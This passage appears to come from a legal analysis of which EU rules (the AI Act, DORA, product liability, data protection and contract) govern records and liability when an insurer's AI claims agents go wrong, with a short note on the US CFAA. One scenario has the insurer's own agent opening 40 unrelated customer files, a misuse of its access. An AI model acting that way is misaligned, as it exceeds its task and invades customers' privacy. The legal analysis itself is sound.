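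We assume that the insurer, the vendor and the customers are all in one EU country that has transposed the Product Liability Directive, and that the insurer is large enough for DORA to apply.

| Rule | Record it requires | Underpayment of €1,710 | 40 unrelated files |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's high-risk duties | None for household claims | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| DORA | Security logs, with some discretion over detail | May help to trace the error | Access log may reveal the files |
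| Insurance policy | No agent log | Insurer pays the claimant | Does not apply |
| Product Liability Directive | None directly | Excludes financial loss | Excludes invasions of privacy |
| Data protection law | Evidence that the insurer complies, and a record of any breach | Little relevance | Insurer may have to compensate customers for damage they prove |
| Contract with the vendor | Whatever the companies agree | May cover the insurer's extra costs | Little relevance, since the insurer's own agent opened them |

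The insurer still has to pay the claimant the missing €1,710. It cannot recover that sum from the vendor, because it would have owed the claimant the same amount if the vendor had read the receipt correctly. It can claim at most the extra costs, such as staff time and interest on the late payment.

To make that claim, the insurer needs the photograph it sent and the vendor's reply of €190, both of which it can keep itself. The vendor's internal record of how its agent read the photograph is harder to secure, because none of the rules in the table clearly obliges the vendor to keep it. The insurer should therefore ask for that record in the contract, with a retention period long enough to cover late complaints.

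In the case of the 40 files, the insurer is responsible for both the agent and the database. If an access log shows the intrusions, the insurer has to record the breach and may have to notify the regulator and the customers. A regulator that discovered that the insurer's log omits file reads could treat the omission as a security failure.

The Hawley-Murphy bill would probably not cover the 40 files even if the insurer were American. It relies on the CFAA, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a database do not break that law merely by using it for an improper purpose. If the insurer had given its agent access to every customer's file, opening 40 of them would be a misuse of that access but not hacking. The bill could apply if the agent had bypassed a restriction, and a record of its permissions at the time would show whether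 a restriction existed.
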